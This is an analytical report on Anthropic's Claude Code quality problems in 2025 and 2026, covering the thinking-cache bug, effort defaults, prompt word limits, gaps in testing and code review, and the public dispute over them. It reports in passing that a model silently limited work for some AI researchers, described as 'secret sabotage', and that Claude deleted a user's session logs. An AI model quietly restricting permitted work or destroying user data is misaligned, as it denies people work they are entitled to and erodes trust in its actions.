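By turn 20, Claude should have ten blocks of reasoning to refer to, but it has only one. It can still see its edits, the files it read and everything the programmer wrote. But if it is halfway through the move to the new library, it may find edits with no recorded reason and investigate the question again, or undo part of its own work. Users described this kind of behavior as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

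Interrupting Claude made the problem worse. If the programmer sent another message while Claude was still working ("also update the documentation"), Claude Code treated it as a new turn, and Claude could lose the reasoning behind the unfinished task.

Anthropic has not published how many sessions had the bug, but it says that an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions. If that was true of customers' sessions as well as the company's tests, most people who used Claude Code in a terminal never encountered the bug, however long they left a session idle.

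Anthropic released the fix on April 10 in version 2.1.101. Some users will have received it later, because Claude Code downloads updates in the background but applies them only when the program next starts. A session left open since the beginning of April would have kept running the faulty version. People who keep sessions open for days were the most exposed to the bug, and they were probably also the last to get the fix.

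According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the same release also fixed a separate bug that could drop part of the conversation when a user resumed a large session, because the program followed a dead-end branch of the saved history. This bug may have caused some of the forgetfulness that users noticed.

### Why the bug used up allowances

The bug increased token use because of how the cache works, even though leaving out thinking makes a request shorter.

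The server can reuse stored text only if the new request begins with exactly the same tokens. In the example, the server stored block 10 as part of the conversation on turn 11, but that block is missing on turn 12. The new request matches the stored text only up to where block 10 was, so the server has to process everything after that point again, including text that hasn't changed. The same thing happens on turn 13, when block 11 is missing.

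Anthropic's *Pricing* lists writing text to the cache at 1.25 times the normal input price if the cache lasts five minutes and 2 times if it lasts an hour. Reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal price on most models, so a token that misses the cache and has to be written again costs 12.5 or 20 times as much as one read from it. An April 14 entry in the changelog indicates that subscribers normally had the one-hour cache by then.

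If the nine oldest thinking blocks in a 136,000-token conversation have 4,000 tokens each, clearing them leaves 100,000 tokens. The costs below use Sonnet 4.6's one-hour cache prices ($6 per million tokens written, $0.30 per million read) and exclude new text and Claude's output.

| Request | Work for the server | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return after an hour, nothing cleared | writes 136,000 tokens | $0.82 |
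| Return after an hour, nine blocks cleared | writes 100,000 | $0.60 |
| Next turn as intended | reads 100,000 | $0.03 |
| Next turn with the bug, last 20,000 tokens miss | reads 80,000, writes 20,000 | $0.14 |
| Next turn with the bug, all 100,000 miss | writes 100,000 | $0.60 |

The clearing saves about 22 cents once. If the bug then causes a full miss, the next turn costs an extra 57 cents, more than twice the saving, and the same can happen on every later turn. Even with the smaller miss, the saving is gone after two turns.

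Anthropic has not published the details needed to tell which of the last two rows is closer to the truth. Clearing a block invalidates the cache only from that block onward, so in principle the server can reuse everything before it. To do so, it needs a stored copy that ends just before the cleared block. Without one, it has to start from further back, in the worst case from just after the system prompt.

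A miss also has a smaller proportional effect on a whole turn than on one request, because a turn in Claude Code usually contains several requests, and those after the miss can read the newly written cache. If one request misses completely in a turn of twenty, the total cost rises from 60 cents to $1.17. In a turn of two, it rises from 6 cents to 63 cents. The bug would have been most wasteful for people who asked short questions in a long conversation.

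Users with an API key would see these amounts on their bills. Subscribers would use up their allowance correspondingly faster if Anthropic counts tokens against it roughly in proportion to their price. Anthropic believes that these cache misses caused the separate complaints about usage limits, but it has not published measurements. The complaints had at least one other cause. Until a fix on April 14, subscribers who had turned off telemetry (the usage data Claude Code reports to Anthropic) had a cache that expired after five minutes of inactivity instead of an hour.

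After the postmortem, a Hacker News user called dbeardsl argued that Anthropic should have left the decision to the user, with a message showing how much of the allowance resuming the full session would use and how much dropping old thinking would save. Claude Code had just moved partly in that direction. The April 20 release made the /resume command up to 67% faster on large sessions, and from April 22 the command offered to summarise a large, stale session before rereading it. The cost of idle sessions evidently remained a problem, since Anthropic announced "idle compaction", its term for replacing an idle conversation with a summary, for Claude Code on October 14, 2026, according to the references in dsebastien's *Claude Code Prompt Caching*.

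### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which Anthropic says makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more output tokens. In the weeks before the release, Anthropic tried to make the model less verbose through training, changes to how the product displays thinking, and the system prompt.

One addition to the prompt was an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the wording for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evals it ran, and shipped it with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

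Anthropic has not explained how the limits made Claude's code worse. A plausible reason is that Claude, like the reader, uses the text between tool calls. When adaptive thinking produces no separate reasoning for a step, a sentence or two of ordinary text may be the only record of what Claude has found.

Twenty-five words is enough for a simple finding: "The login test fails because the session token expires before the redirect. I'll extend its lifetime in auth.py, then rerun the tests to confirm." Comparing two possible causes and explaining why one is more likely takes more. The limit on final responses allowed exceptions for tasks that needed more detail, but the limit on text between tool calls did not.

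While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The postmortem doesn't name the eval or say whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points. For a model that had solved 300 of 500 tasks, a drop of three percentage points would leave 285 solved, while a relative drop of 3% would leave 291.

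Identical runs in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues differed enough that either drop could occur by chance in a single run. A drop in two models is better evidence than a drop in one, but Anthropic has not published the number of runs or the results of the other evals. It lists Sonnet 4.6 as affected but gives no figure for it. The 3% is the loss on one set of tasks, and the loss on a particular programmer's work might be much larger or smaller.

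In its summary, the company attributes the harm to the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes", but it doesn't describe those changes. It reverted the prompt on April 20, in version 2.1.116.

InfoQ reported that a Reddit user had found the verbosity instructions still in the system prompt after that date. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise" and "don't narrate deliberation", are not the sentences that Anthropic published. They suggest that Claude Code still contained other instructions to be brief, so Anthropic could have removed the word limits as it said. InfoQ also took the success of the user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This is weak evidence because the workaround was a script aimed at five different problems, and at least one of them, an instruction not to reread files, was unrelated to length.

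### One bug and two misjudged changes

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* calls all three faults bugs. Strictly, a bug is code that doesn't do what its programmers intended, and only the repeated clearing of thinking fits that definition. Anthropic meant to clear old thinking once, but the program cleared it on every turn.

Claude Code applied the medium effort default and the length limits as Anthropic had designed it to, but Anthropic misjudged their effects. The company knew that defaulting to medium effort would reduce quality somewhat and underestimated how much users would mind. It wrongly expected that the length limits would not reduce quality.

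Even without the bug, the caching change would have removed some of Claude's reasoning. In the example, block 3, which contains the reason for choosing the database library, disappears on turn 11 with or without the bug. Anthropic has published no estimate of how much this intended clearing affected the quality of Claude's work.

### Who was affected, and when

All three changes affected Claude Code, the Agent SDK and Cowork. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were exposed to all of them, while Opus 4.7, which wasn't available until April 16, was exposed only to the length limits. Anthropic says that the API was not affected, meaning that a developer's own program, with its own prompt and settings, continued to get the same results from the same requests. But people who ran Claude Code with an API key, or through Bedrock or Vertex AI, also had the medium default, as the April 7 release notes show. In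 2025, cloud customers had avoided most of the trouble because their requests went to different servers, but this didn't protect them from the medium default because it was a setting in Claude Code itself.

The three changes were never all in effect on the same day, because Anthropic fixed the caching bug six days before it introduced the length limits. Some press accounts give the impression that they ran together, such as InfoQ's, whose headline refers to "three overlapping product changes". By the postmortem's dates, only medium effort and the caching bug overlapped, from March 26 to April 7, and none of the changes was active from April 10 to April 16. The release notes differ from the postmortem for Pro and Max subscribers who used the default effort on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6.

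| Period | Active by the postmortem's dates | Active for Pro and Max by the release notes |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–26 | medium effort | medium effort (Max; start unclear for Pro) |
| March 26–April 7 | medium effort, caching bug | medium effort, caching bug |
| April 7–10 | caching bug | medium effort, caching bug |
| April 10–16 | none | medium effort |
| April 16–20 | length limits | medium effort, length limits |
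| April 20–22 | none | medium effort |

These subscribers had no week in mid-April when Claude Code was fully back to normal. A Pro subscriber who complained on April 13 that it was still worse than in February could have been right, even though the postmortem's dates imply that none of the problems were in effect that day.

April 16 was especially confusing for Max subscribers. That week Anthropic (2026) made Opus 4.7 the default model on the Max plan. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* explains that its default effort was xhigh, two levels above medium. A Max subscriber who had never changed the settings could therefore get a stronger model, much more thinking and the harmful word limits in the same update. Even if the results improved, they could still have been worse than they would have been without the limits.

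## How Anthropic, its critics and the doubters read the two episodes

Anthropic, its critics and the doubters disagree mostly about what the two postmortems show, not about the dates or the mechanisms. Anthropic presents the six faults as honest mistakes in a complicated system. Its critics think a shortage of computing power explains more, and they object that the company spoke up too late. The doubters think most of the complaints had little to do with any fault.

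### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's central claim is that it never meant to make Claude worse. In 2025 it ran the same models on three kinds of chip, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. In 2026 the three changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic says the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". A company with this many users receives complaints every day, so the first few reports of a real fault look much like the usual ones. Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first, and the caching bug alone took more than a week to trace.

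Anthropic presents both the lower default effort level and its reversal as responses to what users asked for. It now calls the lower default "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, especially at peak hours (*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, 2026). It rationed capacity through announced usage limits. On March 26, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's technical staff posted that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, and that about 7% of users would reach a limit they would otherwise have avoided. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* also reports Shihipar's denial that the company degrades its models to serve demand.

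Anthropic also points to how much it published. In 2025 it wrote that it doesn't usually share this level of detail about its infrastructure. The Hacker News user levocardia suggested that it did so this time because nobody would have believed a bare denial that it was cutting quality to save money. In 2026 Anthropic opened an account on X to explain product decisions. It told Nolan that the faults had "specific technical causes that we documented in full". After both episodes it thanked the users whose detailed reports had helped it find the causes.

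Many engineers received the 2025 postmortem warmly. Willison wrote in a blog post about *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* that he was "really glad" to see so much detail, though he thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had suffered notably. Clive Chan, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "ML infra is really hard" and congratulated the people who did the debugging and the write-up. InfoQ also quoted Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who agreed that serving a model identically on three hardware platforms is exceptionally difficult but wondered whether the flexibility was worth the problems it caused Anthropic's customers.

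Willison had defended Anthropic before it published the details. Some users thought that its efforts to run its models more efficiently broke its promise to leave released models alone. In the Hacker News thread *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), he replied that the promise was about the weights, and that a company can make the surrounding software faster without breaking such a promise, provided the answers stay as good. He wrote that Anthropic had clearly failed to keep them as good, but was at least treating the failures as bugs and fixing them.

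The 2026 postmortem had a cooler reception, though some people in a Hacker News thread started by mfiguiere thanked Cherny for answering a hostile audience himself. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, called the postmortem "a constructive step" but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), which quotes Jethwa, nevertheless recommends the postmortem's specific commitments as a standard for the industry. Willison advised anyone who builds agents to read the postmortem closely because faults in a harness are "deeply complicated".

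### The critics' case

Critics argue that Anthropic had a strong motive to economise in the spring of 2026. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, and that it had announced fewer multibillion-dollar data-centre deals than some rivals. It had also suffered a series of outages. OpenAI's revenue chief, who had an interest in criticising a competitor, called Anthropic's failure to secure more computing power a "strategic misstep" in an internal memo.

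The three Claude Code changes also fit this motive. Less thinking, shorter requests after a break and fewer words between tool calls would all reduce the computing each subscriber used, although the caching bug ended up increasing it. Anthropic shipped the caching change on March 26, the same day Shihipar announced the tighter peak-hour limits "to manage growing demand".

*The Claude Code Nerf*, an essay written before the second postmortem, makes the economic argument in more general terms. Its main example is Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who analysed thousands of her own Claude Code sessions. Her usage in March would have cost $42,121 at Amazon Bedrock's prices, while her subscription cost $400. That is about 105 times as much, though the essay gives the ratio as 122. Bedrock's prices are what customers pay, so Anthropic's own costs were presumably lower.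 Still, the essay argues that no subscription can cover the cost of the reasoning that the heaviest users want, and that a provider that can't raise its price enough will reduce something subscribers can't see, such as how long the model thinks. The essay calls this an economic problem rather than a moral one and says it will arise in any AI tool sold at a fixed price.

The same essay counts the spring 2026 accusation as the fifth such accusation against Anthropic in eight months. It describes a pattern in which users complain, the company stays quiet, and weeks later the company admits to a bug. It names only three of the four earlier cases: the 2025 bugs, a run of five incidents in December, and a faulty harness release in January. The January case doesn't fit the pattern well, because Shihipar said at the time that Anthropic had introduced the fault on January 26 and rolled it back on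 January 28.

Judging by many of the responses, the delay in 2026 angered people more than the faults. When Laurenzo published her analysis on April 2, Cherny thanked her but disputed its main conclusion. He pointed to adaptive thinking and the medium default, and suggested a higher effort setting. Laurenzo answered that her team had already been using the maximum. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, also set effort to max but still found Claude "extremely sloppy". A lower default could not explain either experience. The caching bug, which affected sessions at any effort level, was active when Laurenzo posted, but Anthropic did not explain it until April 23.

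By then some users felt that the company had made them doubt their own work. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, accused the Claude Code team of "gaslighting anyone who raises concerns". The Hacker News user troupo complained that individual employees had posted replies on X while the official channels stayed silent, and thought Anthropic had acted only because so many people were cancelling. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but told Fortune that "a month to get this out is crummy". Kris Kang, a head of product at the software company JetBrains, told LeadDev that developers who aren't informed of a change have to guess whether the fault lies in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools.

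Critics also accuse Anthropic of presenting deliberate choices as technical accidents. Anthropic intended the caching change to remove old reasoning from idle sessions, and it did not ask users first. The Hacker News user BoppreH asked if this wasn't exactly what people had accused Anthropic of, "silently making Claude dumber on purpose to cut costs". Another commenter, quoted by InfoQ, suspected that the company wanted to spend as little as possible on idle sessions and that latency was "a convenient excuse". A third objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing benchmark results from an older one.

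Only some critics claim that Anthropic lowered quality intentionally. In September 2025 the Hacker News user naiv was sure that it had done so "100% on purpose", because it had run out of capacity or was losing money. Another user, deepdarkforest, accepted that the 2025 bugs were unintentional but worried that once investors' money ran short, providers would be tempted to serve distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. deepdarkforest argued that customers can hold a provider to a promised level of uptime but have no comparable way to prove a loss of quality. Tim Kellogg, who also didn't accuse Anthropic of lowering quality on purpose, appreciated the technical detail in the first postmortem but called it "the minimum level of transparency" and thought users were owed more.

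Critics gained another example in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that silently limited what it would do for some AI researchers and developers. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company backed down after accusations of "secret sabotage". The limits were meant for safety, not to save computing power, but they showed that Anthropic was willing to reduce a model's abilities without telling users.

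### The doubters' case

Doubters point to the many earlier complaints that were never substantiated. On August 30, 2025, Willison reported the fault in Opus 4.1 and called it notable because complaints of degraded quality often turn out "to be unfounded". When users said in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was getting dumber, Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that an investigation had found no widespread issues and that neither the model nor the inference software had changed. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes similar complaints from April 2024, which Anthropic also denied. Some users later reported that performance had returned to normal. If Anthropic's denial was correct, they had perceived both a decline and a recovery although Claude had not changed.

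Rising expectations could produce this effect. Axios describes the theory that people get used to abilities that once seemed magical and start to notice the flaws. They may also give Claude harder work as they come to trust it, and judge the results against how well it did on easier tasks.

Chance could also make Claude seem to have got worse. One Hacker News user asked Claude for a plan for a small app and was delighted with the result. The user then clarified one point in the description and asked again in new chats, without changing any settings. The next attempts were far worse, until a later one matched the first. Someone who had made those requests over several weeks might well have concluded that Anthropic had broken the model and then repaired it. Another user replied that Claude's answers had always varied, so variation alone could not explain a new wave of complaints.

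Doubters reply to this too, arguing that complaints spread. In April 2026 the benchmark company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its hallucination test, and from second place to tenth. It presented this as proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model, a gaming term for deliberately weakening something. Paul Calcraft, an outside software and AI researcher, pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from thirty. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score had dropped by only 2.2 points, mostly because of a single result that BridgeMind had not repeated. Calcraft's correction, reported by VentureBeat, removed one of the most widely shared pieces of evidence that Claude had got worse, though it did not show that Claude was unchanged.

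Some doubters consider even the confirmed faults small. The user extr, who reached Claude through Google's Vertex AI, never noticed a problem in 2025. In the Hacker News thread on *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, extr argued that the trouble was mostly limited to a small share of requests over a week or two, and was much less common than online complaints suggested. The user ispeaknumbers replied, citing Anthropic's figure, that "30% of Claude Code users getting a degraded response is a huge bug."

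Extr replied that 70% were therefore unaffected by the bug, and that one bad message is "basically nothing", but wished Anthropic had published how the bad replies were distributed among users. The user flutas rejected the whole approach, arguing that if a streaming service's high-definition option failed for a random group of subscribers, they would have good reason to complain, however many others could still use it.

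A doubter can accept everything in the second postmortem. Users could undo the effort change themselves, the caching bug did not appear in most command-line sessions, and the word limits lasted four days. None of the six faults was the secret switch to a cheaper model that many people had alleged. On this view, a real fault can coincide with thousands of complaints and have caused only a minority of them.

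### Where the views part

Five questions divide the three camps:

- Did the second episode repeat the failures of the first, or did two different sets of mistakes happen to look alike?
- Did the users who complained identify real faults, or did they mostly notice chance and their own rising expectations?
- Did Anthropic lower quality on purpose, either to save computing power or as an accepted price for something else?
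- Can anyone outside the company tell when quality has changed?
- Should users believe Anthropic's explanations, given that it holds nearly all the evidence?

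## What recurred, and why Anthropic's tests missed both

The two episodes lasted about equally long but arose in different parts of the system.

| | August–September 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at fault | inference layer | harness |
| Products affected | everything on Anthropic's own platform; Bedrock and Vertex AI slightly | Claude Code, the Agent SDK and Cowork; not the API |
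| First fault to last fix | 44 days (August 5 to September 18) | 47 days (March 4 to April 20) |
| Reach reported | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour; about 30% of Claude Code users misrouted at least once | none |
| What first pointed to a fault | users' complaints | users' complaints |
| Remedy | corrected routing, rollbacks, exact top-k | higher default effort, a bug fix, no more length limits, usage limits reset |

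Anthropic's April postmortem doesn't give the share of users, sessions or requests affected by any of the three changes. Its closest statement is that most users kept the medium default, which isn't enough to tell which episode harmed more people. The 47-day figure is based on the postmortem's dates. According to the release notes, the default for Pro and Max subscribers went back up two days later.

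### Why the 2025 bugs took weeks to find

In 2025 Anthropic normally checked a change to its servers with benchmarks, safety evals and performance measurements. Engineers also tested the model by hand and released the change to a small "canary" group first, so that a faulty one would affect few people. All three bugs got past these checks.

One reason is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, while an eval usually scores only the end result. Suppose the output-corruption bug puts a Thai word into a line of code. Claude runs the tests, sees the syntax error, deletes the word and finishes the task, so the eval records a success. A programmer watching the session would still see the gibberish and pay for the extra steps.

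The evals were also too noisy to reveal a small drop in quality. At first the routing bug affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. In an eval of 500 tasks with one request each, about four requests would hit a bug that rare, and Claude might still answer some of those well.

The evals may never have encountered the routing bug. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic promised to run evals continuously on "true production systems" to catch errors like this one, which suggests that its earlier evals often reached the model some other way. A test that goes straight to a correctly configured server can't detect a router sending customers to the wrong one.

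When complaints increased, engineers had little to examine because Anthropic's privacy controls limit their access to users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company therefore depends on users to send in bad answers. A forum post saying that Claude is useless today doesn't include a request that engineers can rerun. The agency Winsome Marketing takes the limits on access as a sign that the company's privacy protections are genuine, and few users would want Anthropic to drop them.

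Anthropic also lacked a clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but that change was routine and nobody immediately suspected it.

### How the 2026 changes got through

Anthropic's employees use Claude Code every day and should have run into the same faults as the public, but many of them had a different version, meant for testing new features. An internal-only experiment with message queuing also made the caching bug harder to reproduce, though Anthropic hasn't explained how. Sending a message while Claude was still working triggered the worst form of the bug, so a change to how such messages are queued might have hidden it.

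Engineers who switched to the public version could still miss the bug, because the change to how Claude Code displays thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The December workaround had similarly hidden the top-k fault.

The caching change also passed several human and automated code reviews. One of the automated reviewers was probably Anthropic's Code Review, a tool that uses a team of Claude agents to look for bugs in each pull request (a proposed change to a program's code). Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced the tool to customers on March 9, seventeen days before the caching change, and said it already ran on nearly every pull request at the company.

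While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran Code Review again on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. The tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 and all the code repositories needed to understand the change, but not with Opus 4.6. The repositories mattered because the bug came from how Claude Code's handling of context interacted with the API and the model's thinking. A reviewer reading only Claude Code's files could see the instruction to keep one thinking block, but not what the server would do with it on later turns.

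This result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew that those pull requests contained a serious bug. It has not said how many times it ran the test, or how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms about sound code. Engineers may ignore a reviewer that often raises false alarms, even when it flags a real bug. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the faulty change, so customers could not have used it to catch a bug like this in March.

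It is more surprising that the bug passed the end-to-end tests, which run the whole program as a user would. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends these tests above all others because they are "difficult to fool". But an end-to-end test follows only the steps someone chose for it. To expose the caching bug, a test had to include a break of over an hour and then at least two more messages, because the first message after the break only triggered the clearing that Anthropic intended.

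Two other methods that Osmani describes would have suited this bug better. In a property test, the programmer states a rule that should always hold, and a program checks it against thousands of generated inputs. The rule here could have been that Claude Code clears old thinking at most once per idle period, and the inputs could have been random sequences of messages and simulated pauses. A differential test runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. If Anthropic had replayed a sample of real sessions, including some with long breaks, through both versions, the missing thinking blocks would have shown up in the requests.

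The length limits passed weeks of internal evals and failed only in the broader set that Anthropic ran during its investigation.

### Would the September promises have caught them?

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to use evals that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, run evals continuously on production systems, and build tools for debugging users' reports faster without giving up their privacy. Less than six months later, it made the first of the three changes to Claude Code covered in the April 2026 postmortem.

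More sensitive evals would not have prevented the change to medium effort, because Anthropic had already measured a loss and accepted it. InfoQ (2026) writes that internal evals and staff use failed to catch any of the three April issues, but this is wrong about the effort change.

Anthropic's evals may still have understated the loss. If medium effort makes no difference on 90 easy tasks but cuts the success rate on ten hard ones from 60% to 40%, the overall score falls by only two points. Someone who uses Claude Code mainly for hard problems would lose a third of their successes. Anthropic has not published its results by difficulty, so users can't tell whether something like this happened.

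The caching bug occurred only after a session had sat idle for an hour, and the tests didn't include such a session. An eval normally gives Claude a task and lets it work until it finishes, so there is no idle hour unless somebody arranges one. Running the same evals continuously on production systems would therefore still miss the bug. If those evals sent requests straight to the API, they would bypass Claude Code and could not detect any of the three changes.

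Better evals had the best chance of catching the length limits, which were missed because the set of tasks was too narrow. An eval for detecting broken servers doesn't need many kinds of programming task, so it could easily miss an instruction that hurts only some of them. If Anthropic had run the public version of Claude Code, with its full system prompt, on a wide range of coding tasks, it might have seen the 3% drop before April 16.

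The dates give little sign that Anthropic debugged faster in 2026 than in 2025, though the faults are too different for a strict comparison. In 2025, Anthropic began to deploy a fix after 30 days for the routing bug, up to eight for the output corruption, and between nine and 17 for the top-k bug, depending on the model. In 2026, by the postmortem's dates, medium effort lasted 34 days, the caching bug 15, and the length limits four. Faster debugging would have helped with the caching bug, because Anthropic needed over a week to find its cause.

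The September promises may have worked better for the inference layer, which was their main focus. In April, Anthropic said it had immediately confirmed that the API and the inference layer were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it had taken weeks to find out what was wrong there. It has not described the checks that made the quick answer possible.

### The April promises

In April 2026 Anthropic promised to:

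- have a larger share of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code;
- improve Code Review, partly by giving it access to additional repositories, and ship the improved version to customers;
- run a broad set of evals for each model on every change to the system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines;
- restrict changes meant for one model to that model;
- use broader evals, gradual rollouts and "soak periods" (time for problems to emerge before a wider release) for any change that might reduce intelligence;
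- explain its product decisions on X and GitHub.

It had also built new tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit.

These promises fit the April faults more closely than the September promises did, but none of them specifically requires testing a session that a user leaves and later resumes. Having more employees use the public build might not have helped, because Anthropic says most command-line sessions on that build did not show the caching bug. To catch a fault like this, the company is relying mainly on better code review.

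#### The system prompt

The best evidence that Anthropic kept its promises concerns the system prompt. In an interview published in July, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar said the prompt now has a code owner, a named person who must approve any change to it. Cat Wu said each model has its own prompt, which makes it easier to keep an instruction written for one model from reaching the others.

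The team had also cut the prompt by 80% for its newest models, after finding that it was "over-constraining" Claude. Wu described instructions that Claude received every time but that were wrong in 10% of cases. The limit of 25 words between tool calls was an instruction of this kind.

Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change had improved results. "We don't have complete confidence," Wu replied. The team starts with external evals that it trusts and adds a larger internal set. It is also writing evals for behaviour that irritates users, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. Wu said these do not yet cover everything. Wu's description roughly matches what Anthropic promised, but it doesn't establish that every prompt change goes through the full set.

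#### Code review

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the team's checks as of October. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. It first runs the tests on its work, and a second agent that hasn't seen the first one's session reads the change. Once a pull request is open, several agents look for bugs, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review looks for security problems. A classifier then rates the change's risk and decides whether it needs approval from two people, one or none. After the merge, Anthropic's employees normally use the new feature first. It then goes to customers who have chosen the newest version, and later to those on the "stable" one.

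The last steps are the kind of gradual rollout that Anthropic promised in April. They also make the promise about the public build harder to keep, because employees who try features early aren't using the same version as the public. Anthropic could divide its staff between the two versions, but it has published no figures on how many use each. Even the team sometimes seems to lose track of which features the public has. When Willison suggested in July that Claude Code wasn't yet running on a rewritten version of Bun, the software that executes it, Shihipar answered, "Internally we have." Willison later found that the public had apparently had it since June 17.

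According to Wang, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have gone up, since reverting 3% of 2,000 changes means 60 reverts, while reverting 5% of 1,000 means only 50. The measure is also poorly suited to silent regressions, because a harmful change counts as a success until somebody notices the harm. The caching bug would have counted as a success for fifteen days.

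Wu told Willison that when a pull request causes an incident, the team adds it to the evals for its automated reviewer. A programmer who blogs as paddo adds in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026) that the team abandons any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise its score. If the team included the April incident, the reviewer now has to catch that caching bug every time, but it is harder to know whether it would catch the next unusual bug.

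The main objection in paddo's post is that every automated reviewer is Claude. If five reviewers each miss a certain bug 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about 1% of the time. If they miss it for the same reason, that figure could be close to 40%. In 51 cases where paddo had another company's model review a change after Claude, the second model found a serious bug 29 times. Paddo admits these numbers are rough. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, the Claude reviews ran at medium effort, and some of the code had changed between the two reviews. Anthropic's test with the caching bug gives the argument some support, since one model found the bug and another missed it, though both were Claude models.

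Wu said that a code owner still manually checks all changes to the core of Claude Code, which presumably includes the code that selects the model's input. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the company's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head. Although this is common in large programs, it makes bugs that involve several components, as the caching bug did, harder for a human reviewer to spot.

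*Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic released a beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests. This seems to meet at least the spirit of the promise to share better code review with customers.

### One failure or two?

The six faults do not have a common cause, and fixing the 2025 faults could not have prevented those of 2026. Correcting the routing, for example, would not have fixed a badly worded system prompt. On this point, the evidence supports Anthropic over those who see the second episode as a simple repeat of the first.

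In both episodes, Anthropic tested Claude under conditions that differed from its customers'. In 2025, its evals probably bypassed the router that sent short requests to the wrong servers, and the top-k bug appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and the debugging tools in use. In 2026, staff used a different build from customers, the test sessions had no long breaks, and the evals covered too few kinds of task. The effort change is the exception, because Anthropic detected the loss in quality and went ahead.

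Five of the six faults, all but the routing bug, also involved something meant to make Claude faster or cheaper to run. An engineer can measure an improvement in speed or cost the same day, but a loss of quality may show up only on certain tasks, or after weeks of complaints. A company that can't see the loss when it weighs such changes will accept too many of them, even if nobody there wants worse answers.

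Anthropic's handling of complaints went wrong in much the same way both times. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* describes the early reports as hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic gave the same explanation seven months later. In 2025 it began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. It reacted sooner in 2026, beginning in early March, within days of the first change. But it still couldn't quickly trace a complaint to the change that caused it, even though it had promised better tools for this in September 2025. In July 2026 Wu was still asking users to "be loud with us" about problems. As long as Anthropic needs many complaints to recognise a fault, many people will have had a worse product by the time it starts looking for the cause.

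## How far the users' evidence was right

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo of AMD filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page, titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". She supported it with an analysis of two months of logs, while most complaints that spring came with a screenshot at most. She used the account name StellarAccident, which people soon traced to her through a LinkedIn post, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

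The logs belonged to Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo on IREE, an open-source AI compiler. He published the full analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Code saves a record of every session on the user's computer, and Vanik had Claude analyse 6,852 of these records, dated January 30 to April 1, from four projects. They contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks. Most of his January logs were missing because, he wrote, Claude had deleted them.

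### What Vanik measured

Vanik counted how many files Claude read for each edit, because a careful programmer reads the surrounding code and anything that depends on a function before changing it. He also counted edits to files that Claude had not recently read, places where Claude reversed itself mid-answer ("no wait"), and times when he had to interrupt it.

| | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
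|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Self-reversals per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

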